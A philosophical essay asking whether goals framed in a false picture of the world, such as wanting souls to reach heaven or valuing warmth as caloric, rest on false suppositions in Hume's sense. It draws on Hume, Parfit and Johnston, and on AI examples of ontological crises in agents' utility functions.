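# Do goals framed in a mistaken ontology rest on false suppositions?

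## What is a goal framed in a mistaken ontology?

An ontology is the set of kinds of things in a person's or an agent's picture of the world. Most people's ontologies include tables and other people, and some also include ghosts. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed it for the model a machine uses to predict the effects of its actions. An ontology is mistaken when it includes things that do not exist or misdescribes things that do.

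People want things as described in their ontology. A goal is framed in a mistaken ontology if its object would exist only if a false picture of the world were true, or if its object exists but is not what the person takes it to be. For example, if there are no souls, bringing souls to heaven is such a goal.

A goal like this may itself be mistaken, as a belief can be, or the mistake may lie only in the belief behind it. A natural starting point is David Hume's claim in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition or when we choose inadequate means to satisfy it. Passions here include desires as well as emotions such as hope and fear, and a false supposition is a false belief on which the passion depends.

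It matters whether a goal is final, meaning the person wants the thing for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning she wants it only as a means to something else. In *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, Richard Chappell (2009) considers someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because he expects a novel and pleasant taste. He really wants the taste, so any other source of it would do just as well. An ultimate desire, in its pure form, rests on no further expectation of this kind, so nothing can substitute for its object.

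Suppose a believer campaigns for church attendance because she thinks it gets souls into heaven. She could be wrong in two ways. If attendance does nothing for a soul's prospects, she has a false belief about means. When she discovers this, she will drop the campaign and look for something that works better, because she still has the goal of getting souls into heaven. If there are no souls, she is mistaken about what there is to aim at, and no campaign would work better, whatever she learned about causes and effects.

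These errors can be hard to tell apart. Someone might want souls in heaven only because he wants people to be as happy as possible and thinks they would be happiest there. For him the soul is part of the means, and if he stops believing in it he can pursue happiness on earth instead. The difficult goals are the final ones, where the person wants the supposed thing for its own sake. It is hard to say how many believers have such a goal, as most people's religious motives are probably mixed.

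### Three cases

The soul example comes from Tegmark (2014). *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first the machine tries to make people more compassionate and to increase church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. Tegmark asks "Now what?" but doesn't answer. A human believer who wants souls to reach heaven for its own sake would face the same puzzle. The case stipulates, contrary to what many people believe, that there are no souls, so the object of the goal doesn't exist.

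Sometimes the object exists, but the person has the wrong idea of what it is. Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry*, published in English in 1790, attributed heat to a subtle fluid that works its way between the particles of a body and pushes them apart. On his account, the same body is solid, liquid or vapour depending on how much of the fluid it holds. He called the fluid caloric to distinguish it from the sensation of warmth it causes, since "heat" could mean either. He allowed that the fluid might be hypothetical, and in fact it does not exist. The heat of a body is the disordered motion of its particles.

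This piece of chemistry becomes a case about goals if we add somebody who cares about warmth. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the online encyclopedia Arbital, imagines people who value warmth as an end. They want the world around them actually to be warm, just as we want our friends to be happy and wouldn't be content if we only believed they were. If one of these people accepts Lavoisier's theory, she values warmth while taking it to be a fluid.

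Lavoisier distinguished the sensation of heat from its cause, which he called caloric, and the example depends on that distinction. If she wanted only the sensation, a good coat would satisfy her and no theory of heat would matter. She must instead want something in the world, namely *warmth*, which she believes is caloric. If she had come to believe that the fluid itself is what makes warm things good, her position would be much closer to that of the believer in souls, because neither the fluid nor the soul exists. Arbital treats that variant separately, and anyone who uses the example should too. In the example as it stands, the thing she cares about existed all along, and it melted ice both before and after people learned what it was.

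In the remaining case, nobody is wrong about the object in any ordinary sense. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, imagined a robot that finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics. Its goal is a utility function, a rule that takes those objects as inputs and gives every possible state of the world a number, higher for better states. A prankster then replaces the world model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the inputs it needs, and the robot's program crashes.

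The coins are still under the sofa. They are real but not fundamental, and the robot's new model describes particles and has no entry for coins. It is debatable whether the old ontology was mistaken at all. Its only fault was to treat coins as basic when they consist of smaller things, and most of us do the same. The coin case is therefore a borderline example, which makes it useful for separating problems caused by a false belief from problems caused only by a change of vocabulary.

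De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, coined the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when it replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well-defined in the new one. In his example, which is close to the coin case, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how it should score a given state of the world.

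De Blanc counts any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal as an agent, and he thinks humans go through such crises too. An entry on the online forum LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai disagreed because a world without gods still contains the self, other people and ordinary matter, so most of the old picture survives. Both sides have a point, since we can infer little about how much a revision damages a particular goal from how drastic the revision is. The believer's picture of the world changes rather little, yet the change may take away the one thing her goal was about, while the robot's picture changes completely but everything it was collecting remains.

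### Two questions

One can ask whether any of these goals rests on a false supposition, and also what happens to it once the agent corrects its ontology. People often conflate these questions. Tegmark, for instance, writes that a better understanding of reality may show old goals to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". "Misguided" is a criticism of a goal, but "undefined" means that the goal no longer ranks one outcome above another, which is not a criticism, or at least not the same one.

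A desire can be "founded on" a belief in several senses. The belief may have caused the desire, as when a child hears about heaven and comes to want it for everyone. It may sustain the desire, which would fade without it. Or it may justify the desire in the person's own eyes. A belief can play one of these roles without playing the others. Chappell points out that someone may want a thing entirely for its own sake even though the desire depends, purely psychologically, on an expectation that is not part of what he wants.

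Three things could happen to the goal, and the caloric case illustrates all of them. Suppose the person who valued warmth gave each state of the world, s, a score U(s) based on how much caloric she believed it contained. She then learns that caloric does not exist.

She might stop caring about warmth. The goal is then dissolved, meaning she no longer uses U and acts on whatever else she wants. Alternatively, she might keep U exactly as it was. Since no state contains any caloric, U(s) is zero for every s, so the expected score of every action is zero too. She still has the goal, but it is inert, meaning it never favours one action over another. Or she might start scoring states by the disordered motion of particles, in which case the goal is redirected to something in the corrected picture.

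An inert goal is easy to confuse with a dissolved one, because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the person accepts the new ontology. But someone with an inert goal would want caloric if she learned that a laboratory had found some after all, while someone whose goal had dissolved would not.

Some philosophers would object that a goal which favours no action is not a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act or, more carefully, with a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about the desired thing. Critics give the example of a person who wants pi to be a rational number. No action could serve that want, and she may know this. Defenders can answer that she has only a wish, or that she has the disposition but is too sensible to act on it. Other theories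 tie desire to pleasure, so an ex-believer who still enjoys the thought of souls in heaven might count as wanting them to be there. The label "inert goal" can describe such a person's condition without committing anyone to a theory of desire.

Even if the person in the caloric case did base her love of warmth on a false supposition about a fluid, that does not settle what happens to her goal when she learns she was wrong. Arbital describes two agents she might become. One has erased every feeling about warmth and is content to have done so. The other feels about disordered kinetic energy as she used to feel about warmth, and is equally content. Neither agent contradicts itself or wants to become the other. So even if she must be consistent, her goal could either dissolve or move to a new object.

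Arbital recommends the move, explicitly as a claim about what she should do. Its argument doesn't rule out a further principle, beyond consistency, that would decide the matter. But that principle would need its own defence, and the falsity of the caloric theory doesn't provide one.

Dai's robot is an opposite case that supports the same point. The robot has no false belief about whether coins exist, but its goal still stops working.

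### Why it matters for Hume

Readers usually take Hume to have held that reason serves our ends and cannot criticise them. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) gives a strong modern statement of the Humean view, defending the thesis that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among its premises. Ordinary practical thinking fits this well. I want to be warm, I learn that a fire would warm me, and I come to want a fire. My desire for a fire gets its force from my desire to be warm.

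The believer in souls does not obviously fit the usual reading of Hume. Her new premise, that there are no souls, is a factual claim. If she reasons from it to giving up a goal she held for its own sake, then reason has more influence over our ends than that reading allows.

A Humean has several ways of resisting this. He can say that her goal was instrumental, and that closer questioning would reveal that she wanted souls in heaven for the sake of something else, such as happiness or justice. He can say that the goal is inert, because she has learned through reasoning that nothing will satisfy it but she still has it. Or he can accept that the goal is gone and deny that she reasoned her way out of it, since beliefs can cause desires to lapse without reasoning, much as fatigue does. Only a case in which reasoning eliminates a final goal would seriously challenge Sinhababu's thesis. It is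 less clear that such a case would trouble Hume himself, who listed belief in objects that do not exist among the suppositions that can make a passion unreasonable.

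## Does Hume's test cover a desire for something that does not exist?

Hume states his test while arguing that reason and passion can never conflict. He writes that a passion is an "original existence" with no "representative quality", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything. An idea is a copy, so it can conflict with the truth by failing to match what it copies. Hume compares being angry with being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A man's height can't be false, because it isn't about anything, and Hume thinks the same is true of a man's anger.

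Still, Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two senses, when it rests on a false supposition or when we choose inadequate means to satisfy it. In both cases the fault lies in a judgment that accompanies the passion, since judgments can be false. He first describes the false supposition as one "of the existence of objects, which really do not exist", as when I fear a burglar downstairs but the noise was the cat. If a passion has neither fault, the understanding can't justify or condemn it, even if I prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on my finger.

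Hume treats calling a passion unreasonable as a concession to ordinary speech, since strictly the judgment is unreasonable and the passion is not. In Book 3 of the *Treatise*, he calls it an "abusive way of speaking" to attribute the falsehood of a judgment to an action connected with it. So for Hume, no goal is itself mistaken in the way that a belief is. If there are no souls, a believer who wants souls to reach heaven is wrong about what exists, but her goal is not a further error. The remaining question is whether her goal is founded on that false belief.

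Hume also says that our passions yield to reason "without any opposition" the moment we see that the supposition behind them is false. In his example, someone longs for a fruit because they think it tastes excellent, and the longing ceases when they are convinced that it doesn't. Hume can accept that reasoning sometimes ends a desire while denying that reason ever opposes one, because reason removes the belief on which the desire depended. If the believer stopped wanting souls in heaven on learning that there were none, the change would be consistent with Hume's account.

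### What a desire supposes

Hume's examples of passions founded on belief in nonexistent objects are hope, fear, grief, joy, despair and security (roughly, confidence). Desire is not among them, though the omission may be accidental, since he introduces the list with "such as" and mentions longing for the fruit a few lines later. Desire does differ from the passions he names, however. In a later section, Hume distinguishes several of them by how likely their objects are. A good produces joy when it is certain or probable and hope when it is uncertain, and an evil likewise produces grief or fear. Desire, he says, arises from "good consider'd simply". Joy and hope therefore involve some view about whether a thing is so, but a person can desire it merely by thinking of it as good.

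Hume's test can't require the desired thing to exist. Anyone who wants to build a house wants something that doesn't exist yet, and Hume himself speaks of an object "whose existence we desire". If the thing's not existing were enough to make a desire unreasonable, nearly every desire would be. The test has to apply to what the person assumes in wanting the thing, and those assumptions can involve existence in four ways.

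A person may take it for granted that the object of her desire already exists. Someone who wants to serve God, for example, believes that there is a God whose wishes she could carry out. If there is no God, her desire rests on supposing that something exists when it doesn't, so Hume's test applies to it as worded. The test doesn't apply to someone who wants to serve God if there is one, or who merely wishes that God existed, because neither desire depends on supposing that God exists.

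The believer who wants souls to reach heaven wants a future state of affairs, just as the builder who wants a house does. But the builder assumes that there are bricks, or at least clay, and the believer assumes that there are souls and a heaven for them to reach. Hume requires only that the passion be founded on supposing the existence of "objects" that are not there, and souls would be such objects, even if they are not the object *of the passion*. A widow who hopes that her husband's soul will reach heaven has one of the passions on Hume's list, and her hope depends on a belief in souls. It would be strange if her hope were unreasonable but her desire for the same outcome, resting on the same belief, were not. Hume's test therefore covers the believer's goal, so long as her belief in souls is what supports it.

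Hume's theory of ideas complicates the case of the soul. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he remarks that he can imagine the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavement and ruby walls, though he never saw such a city. He can build the idea out of gold, rubies and streets. But as Qu and Radcliffe explain in their encyclopedia entry *David Hume*, he looked for an impression of an enduring self beneath our perceptions, found none, and concluded that we have no idea of such a thing. If the believer means that kind of self by "soul", Hume ought to say that she has no idea of what she claims to want, which is a worse position than having a false belief about it. But most believers probably mean something less abstract, such as their grandmother still thinking and feeling after her death. Hume can allow that idea, and the belief that it corresponds to something can be false.

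The third possibility is that the object need only be possible. An inventor who wants to build a perpetual motion machine, one that would run forever without a source of energy, knows that no such machine exists but believes that one could. His belief is false, but it is not a belief that anything exists, so Hume's wording about nonexistent objects doesn't cover his desire. His attempts to build the machine are unreasonable in Hume's other sense, because no arrangement of wheels and weights can achieve his end. But that criticism applies only to his attempts, and it would not apply if he wanted the machine without trying to build it.

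Hume's remarks elsewhere support different answers about the inventor. In the introduction to the *Treatise*, Hume says that a desire vanishes as soon as we learn that we can't satisfy it. If so, the inventor's desire depends on his belief that the machine is possible. And when Hume restates his test just before the fruit example, he speaks of a passion "founded on a false supposition" and doesn't mention existence. Under that looser wording, the test covers the inventor. But Hume also describes a man who trembles at the edge of a precipice though he knows that he is perfectly safe. The man fears a harm he admits is impossible, because its nearness affects his imagination as certainty would. So some passions need only a vivid idea, not a belief that their object is possible. If the inventor's desire is like that, it isn't founded on his false physics.

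The fruit is an example of the fourth way, since it exists and the person who wants it is wrong only about its taste. Any reading of the test must cover this case because it is Hume's own, and that is the best evidence that he meant the looser wording. A false supposition can be about what a thing is like as well as whether it exists.

Hume's example is a poor guide to final goals, though. On his general account, the prospect of pleasure from an object draws us to it, and this feeling spreads to whatever we find to be its causes or effects. The fruit in his example, like Chappell's exotic fruit, appeals only for its taste, so another would do. The believer who wants souls in heaven for their own sake may have no comparable further desire to return to. In Hume's one worked example of a correction that ends a longing, something the person wanted survives the correction, so the example doesn't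 show that a final goal would end as easily.

### Desires that don't come from expected pleasure

Hume says that some passions arise from good and evil, by which he means pleasure and pain, but that others arise from "a natural impulse or instinct, which is perfectly unaccountable". Among the latter he lists the desire to see our enemies punished and our friends happy, along with hunger, lust and a few other bodily appetites. These passions produce pleasure and pain rather than arising from them. For example, a man enjoys his dinner because he is hungry, but he did not become hungry by working out that he would enjoy it.

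An instinctive desire therefore can't be founded on a false belief that its object will be pleasant, as the longing for the fruit was. But Hume's test still applies to instinctive goals. My wish for a friend's happiness may come from instinct, yet I can't have it, at least in that form, without believing that I have a friend. If somebody writing me letters invented him, my wish was founded on the false supposition that he exists. A believer who wants happiness for souls out of plain kindness is in the same position.

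It is less clear what would remain after such a discovery. Scholars disagree about whether Hume's instincts are passions. Qu and Radcliffe report Rachel Cohon's suggestion that the instincts are standing states that sometimes give rise to particular desires and aversions, but they also point out that Hume names some instincts as examples of "real passions". If Cohon is right, the believer's kindness is an instinct, and her wish for the salvation of souls is a desire it produced once she believed in souls. Hume's test would then apply to the desire and not to the kindness, which could go on to produce other desires. If the instincts are passions, there is no such neat division, and one would have to ask how much each instinctive passion presupposes.

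People can also come to care about a goal by pursuing it. Hume compares philosophy with hunting, where the pleasure lies in the exercise and the difficulty. A hunter may think little of the game itself, but during the chase he becomes attached to catching it and is sorry when he misses. Someone who had spent thirty years working to save souls might become attached to that goal in the same way, whatever first led her to it.

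Her attachment could still depend on a belief. Hume describes a rich man who has no need of the meat but enjoys shooting partridges. He gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because he thinks they are useless. Hume also describes scholars who care nothing for the interests of mankind, yet lose all relish for their studies if they become convinced that their discoveries are of no consequence. In both cases a belief about usefulness sustains a passion, although usefulness is not what the person wants. Such a belief is easy to overlook when deciding whether a final goal depends on any belief.

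### How can a passion that represents nothing rest on a belief?

Hume's claim about original existences makes the idea of a foundation puzzling. If a desire to serve God has no more reference to God than a man's height has, it is hard to see how God's existence could matter to it, or even what makes it a desire to serve God rather than a desire for something else. Annette Baier, a leading interpreter of Hume, called the paragraph containing this claim "very silly" for a related reason. She thought the claim conflicted with his statement elsewhere in the *Treatise* that passions are directed on objects.

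According to Cottrell (2021), in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*, a passion can have an object without representing it, if it is suitably related to an idea that does. On one version of this view, the relation is causal, so saying that someone's desire has God as its object means that an idea of God caused the desire. The idea represents God, while the desire is a feeling that moves the person to act. A passion founded on a supposition is then one that a belief has caused.

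Hume's account of how reason influences us supports this reading. In Book 3, he says that reason can excite a passion by informing us of the existence of something which is a "proper object" of it. "Excite" is a causal word, and Hume probably uses "proper" to mean only that some things are apt to set off some passions, though the word can suggest that a passion could have the wrong object. In Book 2, he writes of an object that, by the "original formation of our faculties", is "fitted to excite an appetite". If a true belief that such an object exists can excite a passion, so can a false one, and the believer's desire would be a passion excited in this way.

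Interpreters disagree about why Hume denied that passions represent anything. Cohon and Owen (1997), in *Hume on representation, reason and motivation*, explain the denial through Book 1, where ideas represent impressions by being copies of them. On their reading, passions represent nothing because they are impressions and not copies. Cottrell objects that this doesn't fit Hume's account of sympathy. When I catch your sadness, my idea of your sadness turns into sadness of my own. My sadness comes from that idea and closely resembles it, so it seems to be a copy, but as a passion it should represent nothing. On either view, a belief can still produce a passion, which is all the causal reading requires.

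But on a workable causal reading, a passion is founded on a belief when the belief sustains it, not merely when the belief helped cause it. Suppose a man wrongly thinks he is about to miss his train, runs to the station and arrives thirsty. His false belief caused his thirst, but nobody would say the thirst was founded on it, and he will be just as thirsty when he learns that the train is late. In Hume's fruit example, by contrast, the longing ceases when the belief does, so the belief must have been sustaining it. Hume gives no definition of "founded", so later philosophers have to make this precise.

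A rival reading takes "founded on" to be about justification. Qu and Radcliffe point out that the phrase is ambiguous when Hume says, in discussing induction, that our inferences about the unobserved are not founded on reason. He could mean that reason doesn't cause them or that it doesn't justify them. They do not extend the point to the passions, but the same ambiguity arises there. On the justification reading, the believer's faith in souls gave her a bad reason for her goal. The best evidence for this reading is Hume's remark that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion that has neither of the two faults. He seems to imply that it can condemn a passion that has one.

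But Hume takes this back in the same paragraph, when he says that the passion, properly speaking, is not what is unreasonable. Commentators differ on how seriously to take the correction. *Was Hume a Humean?* (Millgram 1995) quotes a then unpublished paper by Nicholas Sturgeon, who found three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise*. Sturgeon dismissed the strict account as "not worth taking seriously" and said he respected Hume too much to believe that Hume took it seriously either.

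Millgram reads the Hume of the *Treatise* as denying that any reasoning leads to a desire, including reasoning from ends to means. Suppose I want a persimmon because I expect it to be delicious, and then realise that it is unripe and will taste chalky. Most people would stop wanting it, and it is useful for us to be built that way. But on this reading, if I go on wanting it I make no mistake, because nothing could count as a reason to stop. Millgram's best evidence is in Book 3, where Hume says that false judgments make passions unreasonable only in a "figurative and improper way of speaking".

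This view is hard to accept, but it fits the passage better than the justification reading. Hume makes the correction in both books, and it follows directly from his claim that passions have no content that truth or reason could contradict. Readers who set it aside may be improving his position, and Hume himself may have come to want it improved. According to Qu and Radcliffe, his *Dissertation on the Passions* of 1757, generally considered a reworking of Book 2, omits the argument that reason and passion cannot be opposed. Cottrell argues that he abandoned the claim that passions represent nothing, and Millgram suggests that he may later have allowed for reasoning about means.

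Scholars also dispute whether a belief can produce a passion by itself. On the traditional reading, a desire or some other passion must already be present. Cohon is among those who disagree. *Reason, Morality, and Hume’s “Active Principles”* (2008), a commentary on her book about Hume's ethics, describes her Hume as holding that reason alone does not motivate, but that both beliefs and passions do. According to Qu and Radcliffe, her side relies on Hume's statements that passions arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain, which it takes to be a belief, and on the Book 1 section "Of the influence of belief". Radcliffe answers that when prospective pleasure gives rise to a motive, the force need not come from the belief, and that beliefs influence behaviour only where some passion is present.

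Who is right affects what the believer would still want if she lost her faith. If her belief in heaven produced her desire by itself, losing the belief could leave her with nothing in the desire's place. If the belief worked on a passion she already had, perhaps a wish for people to be happy, that passion will still be there when her faith has gone. Hume doesn't settle which of these happens, and it may well vary between believers.

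### Which goals does the test cover?

Hume's test applies most clearly to goals that presuppose something that doesn't exist, such as serving God or bringing souls to heaven. Hume says that a passion must be *accompanied* by a false judgment to be unreasonable, but the two faults he describes require more than that. The test applies only while the passion is founded on the false judgment or the judgment leads someone to choose the wrong means.

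Someone who values warmth may falsely believe that it is a fluid called caloric. If she valued warmth before she heard of the caloric theory and would still value it if she gave the theory up, the false belief accompanies her goal but the goal is not founded on it, so Hume's test doesn't count against the goal. If she values warmth only because she thinks it is that fluid, the test does count against it.

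Collecting coins is not unreasonable in either sense, at least for a human collector who learns particle physics. Even if he used to think coins were basic, it is hard to imagine that his interest in them depended on that belief.

Hume says that a passion yields when we discover that the supposition behind it is false. He doesn't consider whether it might attach itself to something similar that does exist. Nor does he discuss a goal that survives the discovery, presumably because he thought this would seldom happen, but his principles have an odd implication for such a goal. Suppose the believer becomes convinced that there are no souls but still wants them to reach heaven. Her goal used to be founded on a false supposition, but now she supposes nothing false, and if she does nothing to pursue the goal, she chooses no inadequate means. Her desire is therefore no longer unreasonable by Hume's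 test, even though it is more peculiar than before.

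## How can one tell whether a desire rests on a belief?

Different evidence shows whether a belief caused a desire, whether it sustains the desire, and whether it is the person's reason for it. A person's history shows what caused her desire. To learn what sustains it, one has to work out what she would want if she gave up the belief but changed her mind about nothing else. One can learn her reason by asking her why she wants the thing, and whether she would count it as a point against wanting it if the belief were false.

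A desire often doesn't rest on the belief that caused it. Suppose a man takes up running because a magazine has convinced him that it cures baldness. Ten years later he is bald and has forgotten the magazine, but he still runs because he loves running. The belief caused his desire but has no other connection with it.

A father wants his daughter to do well at school. He believes he is her biological father, and if a test showed otherwise he would stop caring how she did, though he would be shocked to learn this about himself. His belief sustains the desire but isn't his reason for it. If someone asked why he wants her to do well, he would talk about her, not his genes.

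Suppose a politician says she wants high office because her tax plan would help the poor. If an economist convinced her that it would hurt them, she would find another plan and want the office as much as before. She need not be lying, since she does think the plan counts in favour of her having the job, but her ambition doesn't depend on that belief. Whether the plan was ever her real reason depends on what we mean by "reason", but her ambition would survive the loss of the belief either way.

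If Hume's "founded on" means "sustained by", then to apply his test we have to know what a person would want if she lost the belief, which is harder to find out than it sounds.

One difficulty is that a desire can rest on two beliefs, either of which would sustain it alone. A widow gives to her church because she thinks God wants her to, and also because she thinks the money feeds the poor of the parish. If she lost either belief, she would go on giving because of the other. Someone who asked of each belief in turn whether she would still want to give without it would conclude that neither sustains her desire, although together they do.

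We also can't always tell whether a person has given up a belief. The philosopher Derek Parfit points out in *The Unimportance of Identity* that we can be convinced of a view on reflection and still "think and feel as if some different view were true", as when we have a hope or fear that we know to be groundless. Suppose a man who says he doesn't believe in ghosts refuses to sleep in the room where his uncle died. Either he has lost the belief and kept the fear, or he still half believes. His behaviour fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it whether the belief was sustaining the fear.

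### Three people who want to serve God

Ruth wants to serve God because she thinks it will make her happy, in this life or the next. Her motive is what Adams (1997), following the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler, calls "self-love", the desire for one's own long-term happiness or good on the whole. Her desire to serve God rests on her belief that serving him leads to happiness. She would lose interest in serving him if she decided that God exists but does nothing for his servants, or that there is no God, and her self-love would then lead her to try something else. If her belief were false, her mistake would be like taking a useless medicine, and Hume's test applies to it easily.

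Thomas wants to serve God because God is good, and he expects nothing in return. He believes that God exists and that God is good, but only God's goodness is his reason for wanting to serve him. If Thomas read the Book of Job and became convinced that God was cruel, he would stop wanting to serve him, though he would still believe that God exists.

Thomas does not serve God as a means to anything else, but he may have a more general desire behind it. Perhaps he wants to serve whatever is good and believes that God is the best thing there is. That desire would survive the loss of his faith. Or perhaps he just admires God, as someone can admire a friend's courage without caring about courage in other people. If Thomas lost his faith, an observer might tell which it was by seeing whether he took any interest in serving other good things.

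Clare wants to serve God for its own sake. She would want to even if it made her miserable, and she doesn't give God's goodness as her reason. It is hard to say which belief her desire rests on. Even her belief that God exists, the most obvious candidate, is not her reason for wanting to serve him, since plenty of things exist that she has no wish to serve. If there is no God, she got the concept she uses to state her goal from a false picture of the world, but she did not get a reason for having the goal from it.

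There is still a good argument that Clare's goal rests on a false supposition, because a desire can depend on a belief that isn't a reason for it. A man's reason for wanting to visit his sister isn't that she exists, but if he learned that he had never had a sister, he could not go on wanting to visit her, at least not in the way that leads him to buy a ticket. Clare's desire has similar effects. It gets her out of bed for the early service and makes her worry about whether she has understood God's commands. If she stopped believing in God, these effects would stop, so her belief seems to sustain her desire.

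On the other side, one can argue that having a concept doesn't involve believing that anything answers to it. An atheist understands the word "God" as well as Clare does, or he couldn't deny that God exists. A goal stated in terms of God therefore requires only the concept, and Clare's belief that God exists leads her to think she can act on the goal. A doctor who wants to treat the wounded doesn't lose that desire on a day when nobody is hurt. If Clare lost her faith, she might grieve that there was no one to serve, which would be strange if she no longer wanted to serve. On this view, her churchgoing, rather than her goal, rests on the false supposition.

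Both sides can agree about how Clare would behave and feel without her faith, but they disagree about whether her grief would show that she still had the old desire. I think it would be weak evidence, because people also grieve for desires they have lost, as when someone misses being in love. It would be stronger evidence if Clare regained her faith and immediately wanted to serve God again, without anyone persuading her. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because the belief might have produced the desire a second time.

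The second argument does show that a goal can use terms from a false picture of the world without resting on a false supposition. Clare got the concept of God from people who believed in him. This helped cause her desire, but it doesn't settle whether her own belief sustains it, and the answer could differ between two people who recite the same creed.

### Does concern for one's own future rest on a false belief?

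The fullest dispute of this kind is about the special concern that nearly everyone has for their own future. Most people would say they have this concern because that future will be theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, Plato and Lucretius both took identity to be the basis of this concern but disagreed about what identity consists in, though some scholars read Lucretius differently. Identity here means being the same person, not just a very similar one.

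In Part Three of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that most of us have the wrong idea of what it is for a future person to be us. We assume that it involves a further fact, beyond facts about bodies and experiences, as it would if each of us had a soul. Parfit thought that souls could have existed but that we have no good evidence for them. He defended Reductionism, the view that a person's existence consists only in the existence of a body and a series of mental and physical events. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) concluded that most of us have strong beliefs about our identity, even if we are not aware of them, that these beliefs are false, and that giving them up might affect some of our emotions and moral principles.

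Many people would deny that they believe in souls, so Parfit uses imaginary operations to show that they assume a further fact anyway. In a range of cases he calls the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of your cells with exact duplicates, all at once. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is you. If they replace every cell, many people think that you have died and a copy of you has woken up. At 30, 50 or 70 per cent, most of us don't know what to say, yet we feel that there must be an answer, because it seems that if the person who wakes up is in pain, either you will feel that pain or you won't.

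But every case could have an answer only if, at some point in the range, replacing a few more cells made the difference between your surviving and your dying. That is hard to believe. It might be true if you had a soul, which could stay with your brain up to that point and then leave. Without a soul or something like it, the answer has nothing to depend on. Parfit infers that people who insist on an answer are still thinking, at some level, as if such a thing existed.

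Parfit's claim is about one kind of concern for our own future, anticipation. It isn't about our wish to survive so that we can finish our projects, or about caring for our future selves much as we care about our friends. A parent can care more about her child's pain than about her own, but she can't fearfully anticipate the child's pain as she can her own. Parfit writes that this kind of concern may be weakened, and "be seen to have no ground", if we come to accept Reductionism, and that the false belief "may underlie" it.

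Parfit claims, with hedges, that the concern would weaken if the person gave up the belief, and that the concern has no ground. The first claim implies that the belief has been sustaining the concern, and the second that the belief was a bad reason for it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, someone might agree that he has no good reason for his special dread of tomorrow's operation and still dread it as much as ever.

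Parfit also argues that identity isn't what gives us reason to care about the future. He imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body just like his own. Both people who wake up are psychologically continuous with him, meaning that chains of memory, intention and other mental links connect them to him. He can't be both, since they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But if the surgeons had destroyed one half and transplanted the other, he would have survived, and his relation to the survivor would have been the same as his relation to each of the two. Parfit concludes that the double operation preserves what matters, which he thinks is mostly the psychological relation, even though neither person is him.

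Mark Johnston replied in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997) that our concern for ourselves never depended on the kind of further fact that Parfit rejects. *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* (Bělohrad 2014) sets out the reply in detail. Johnston distinguishes a *superlative* further fact, such as the existence of a soul, from an *ordinary* one, such as that a certain person will be alive tomorrow. A fact about a person differs from a fact about the body that constitutes him, but it doesn't add a new kind of thing to the world. I care about my future self because he will be me, and that can be true even if there are no souls.

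Johnston thinks self-concern belongs with our concern for our friends, families and neighbourhoods. We naturally care about each of them for its own sake. Each of these concerns is reasonable unless somebody gives us grounds to doubt it, and we can't doubt them all at once. On his view, people arrive at the metaphysical picture when they reflect on their concerns, and the concerns never depended on it for their justification.

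Johnston supports this with a story about a space mission from which nobody will return. A machine makes a perfect replica of each astronaut but leaves the original slightly forgetful and disoriented, so the replica is psychologically closer to the astronaut who walked into the machine. He argues that if Parfit is right about what matters, I should want my replica to stay on Earth and should go on the mission myself. But almost anyone would prefer to send the replica. Likewise, if I wanted my friend's replica to stay with me because its memory was better, my friend could fairly complain that I had never cared about *him*.

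The story is persuasive about what we care about, but less so about what our caring depends on. Parfit expects us to keep feeling that identity matters even after we accept Reductionism, because he thinks the false belief is so hard to give up. He could say that this belief explains why I want to send my replica, and he could say the same about my friend, since people who believe they have some deep further identity presumably believe their friends have one too.

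### Can identity matter if what it consists in does not?

Parfit has a more general argument, which Johnston named the "argument from below". If one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter. Personal identity just consists in other facts, such as those about physical and psychological continuity. So personal identity can't matter in itself.

Parfit imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him. Surgeons could replace them with healthy duplicates, either a hundredth of his brain at a time or by removing all the old cells before putting in any new ones. On one common view, he would survive the gradual replacement but die if the surgeons took everything out first. Yet whoever wakes up would have the same new cells and the same apparent memories in both cases. The only difference is the order in which the surgeons work, and Parfit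 thinks that this can't matter in itself. He concludes that his ceasing to exist, in this case, wouldn't matter either.

Johnston reverses the argument, arguing "from above". Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, quotes him as granting that the way the brain keeps our psychology going has no significance in itself, but insisting that it has great derivative significance because we couldn't continue to exist without it. As a parallel, Kowalczyk asks us to suppose that pain turned out to be the firing of certain nerve fibres, and that some other fibres differed from these only in being slightly thicker. Nobody cares about the thickness of nerve fibres as such, but after that discovery we would think it important.

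Johnston also objects that if everything consists in fundamental particles, and facts about particles don't matter in themselves, the argument from below implies that nothing matters. Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and reductionism*, had already argued that the boundaries we care about don't have to match those of metaphysics. He wrote that when our concerns survive criticism, these boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets".

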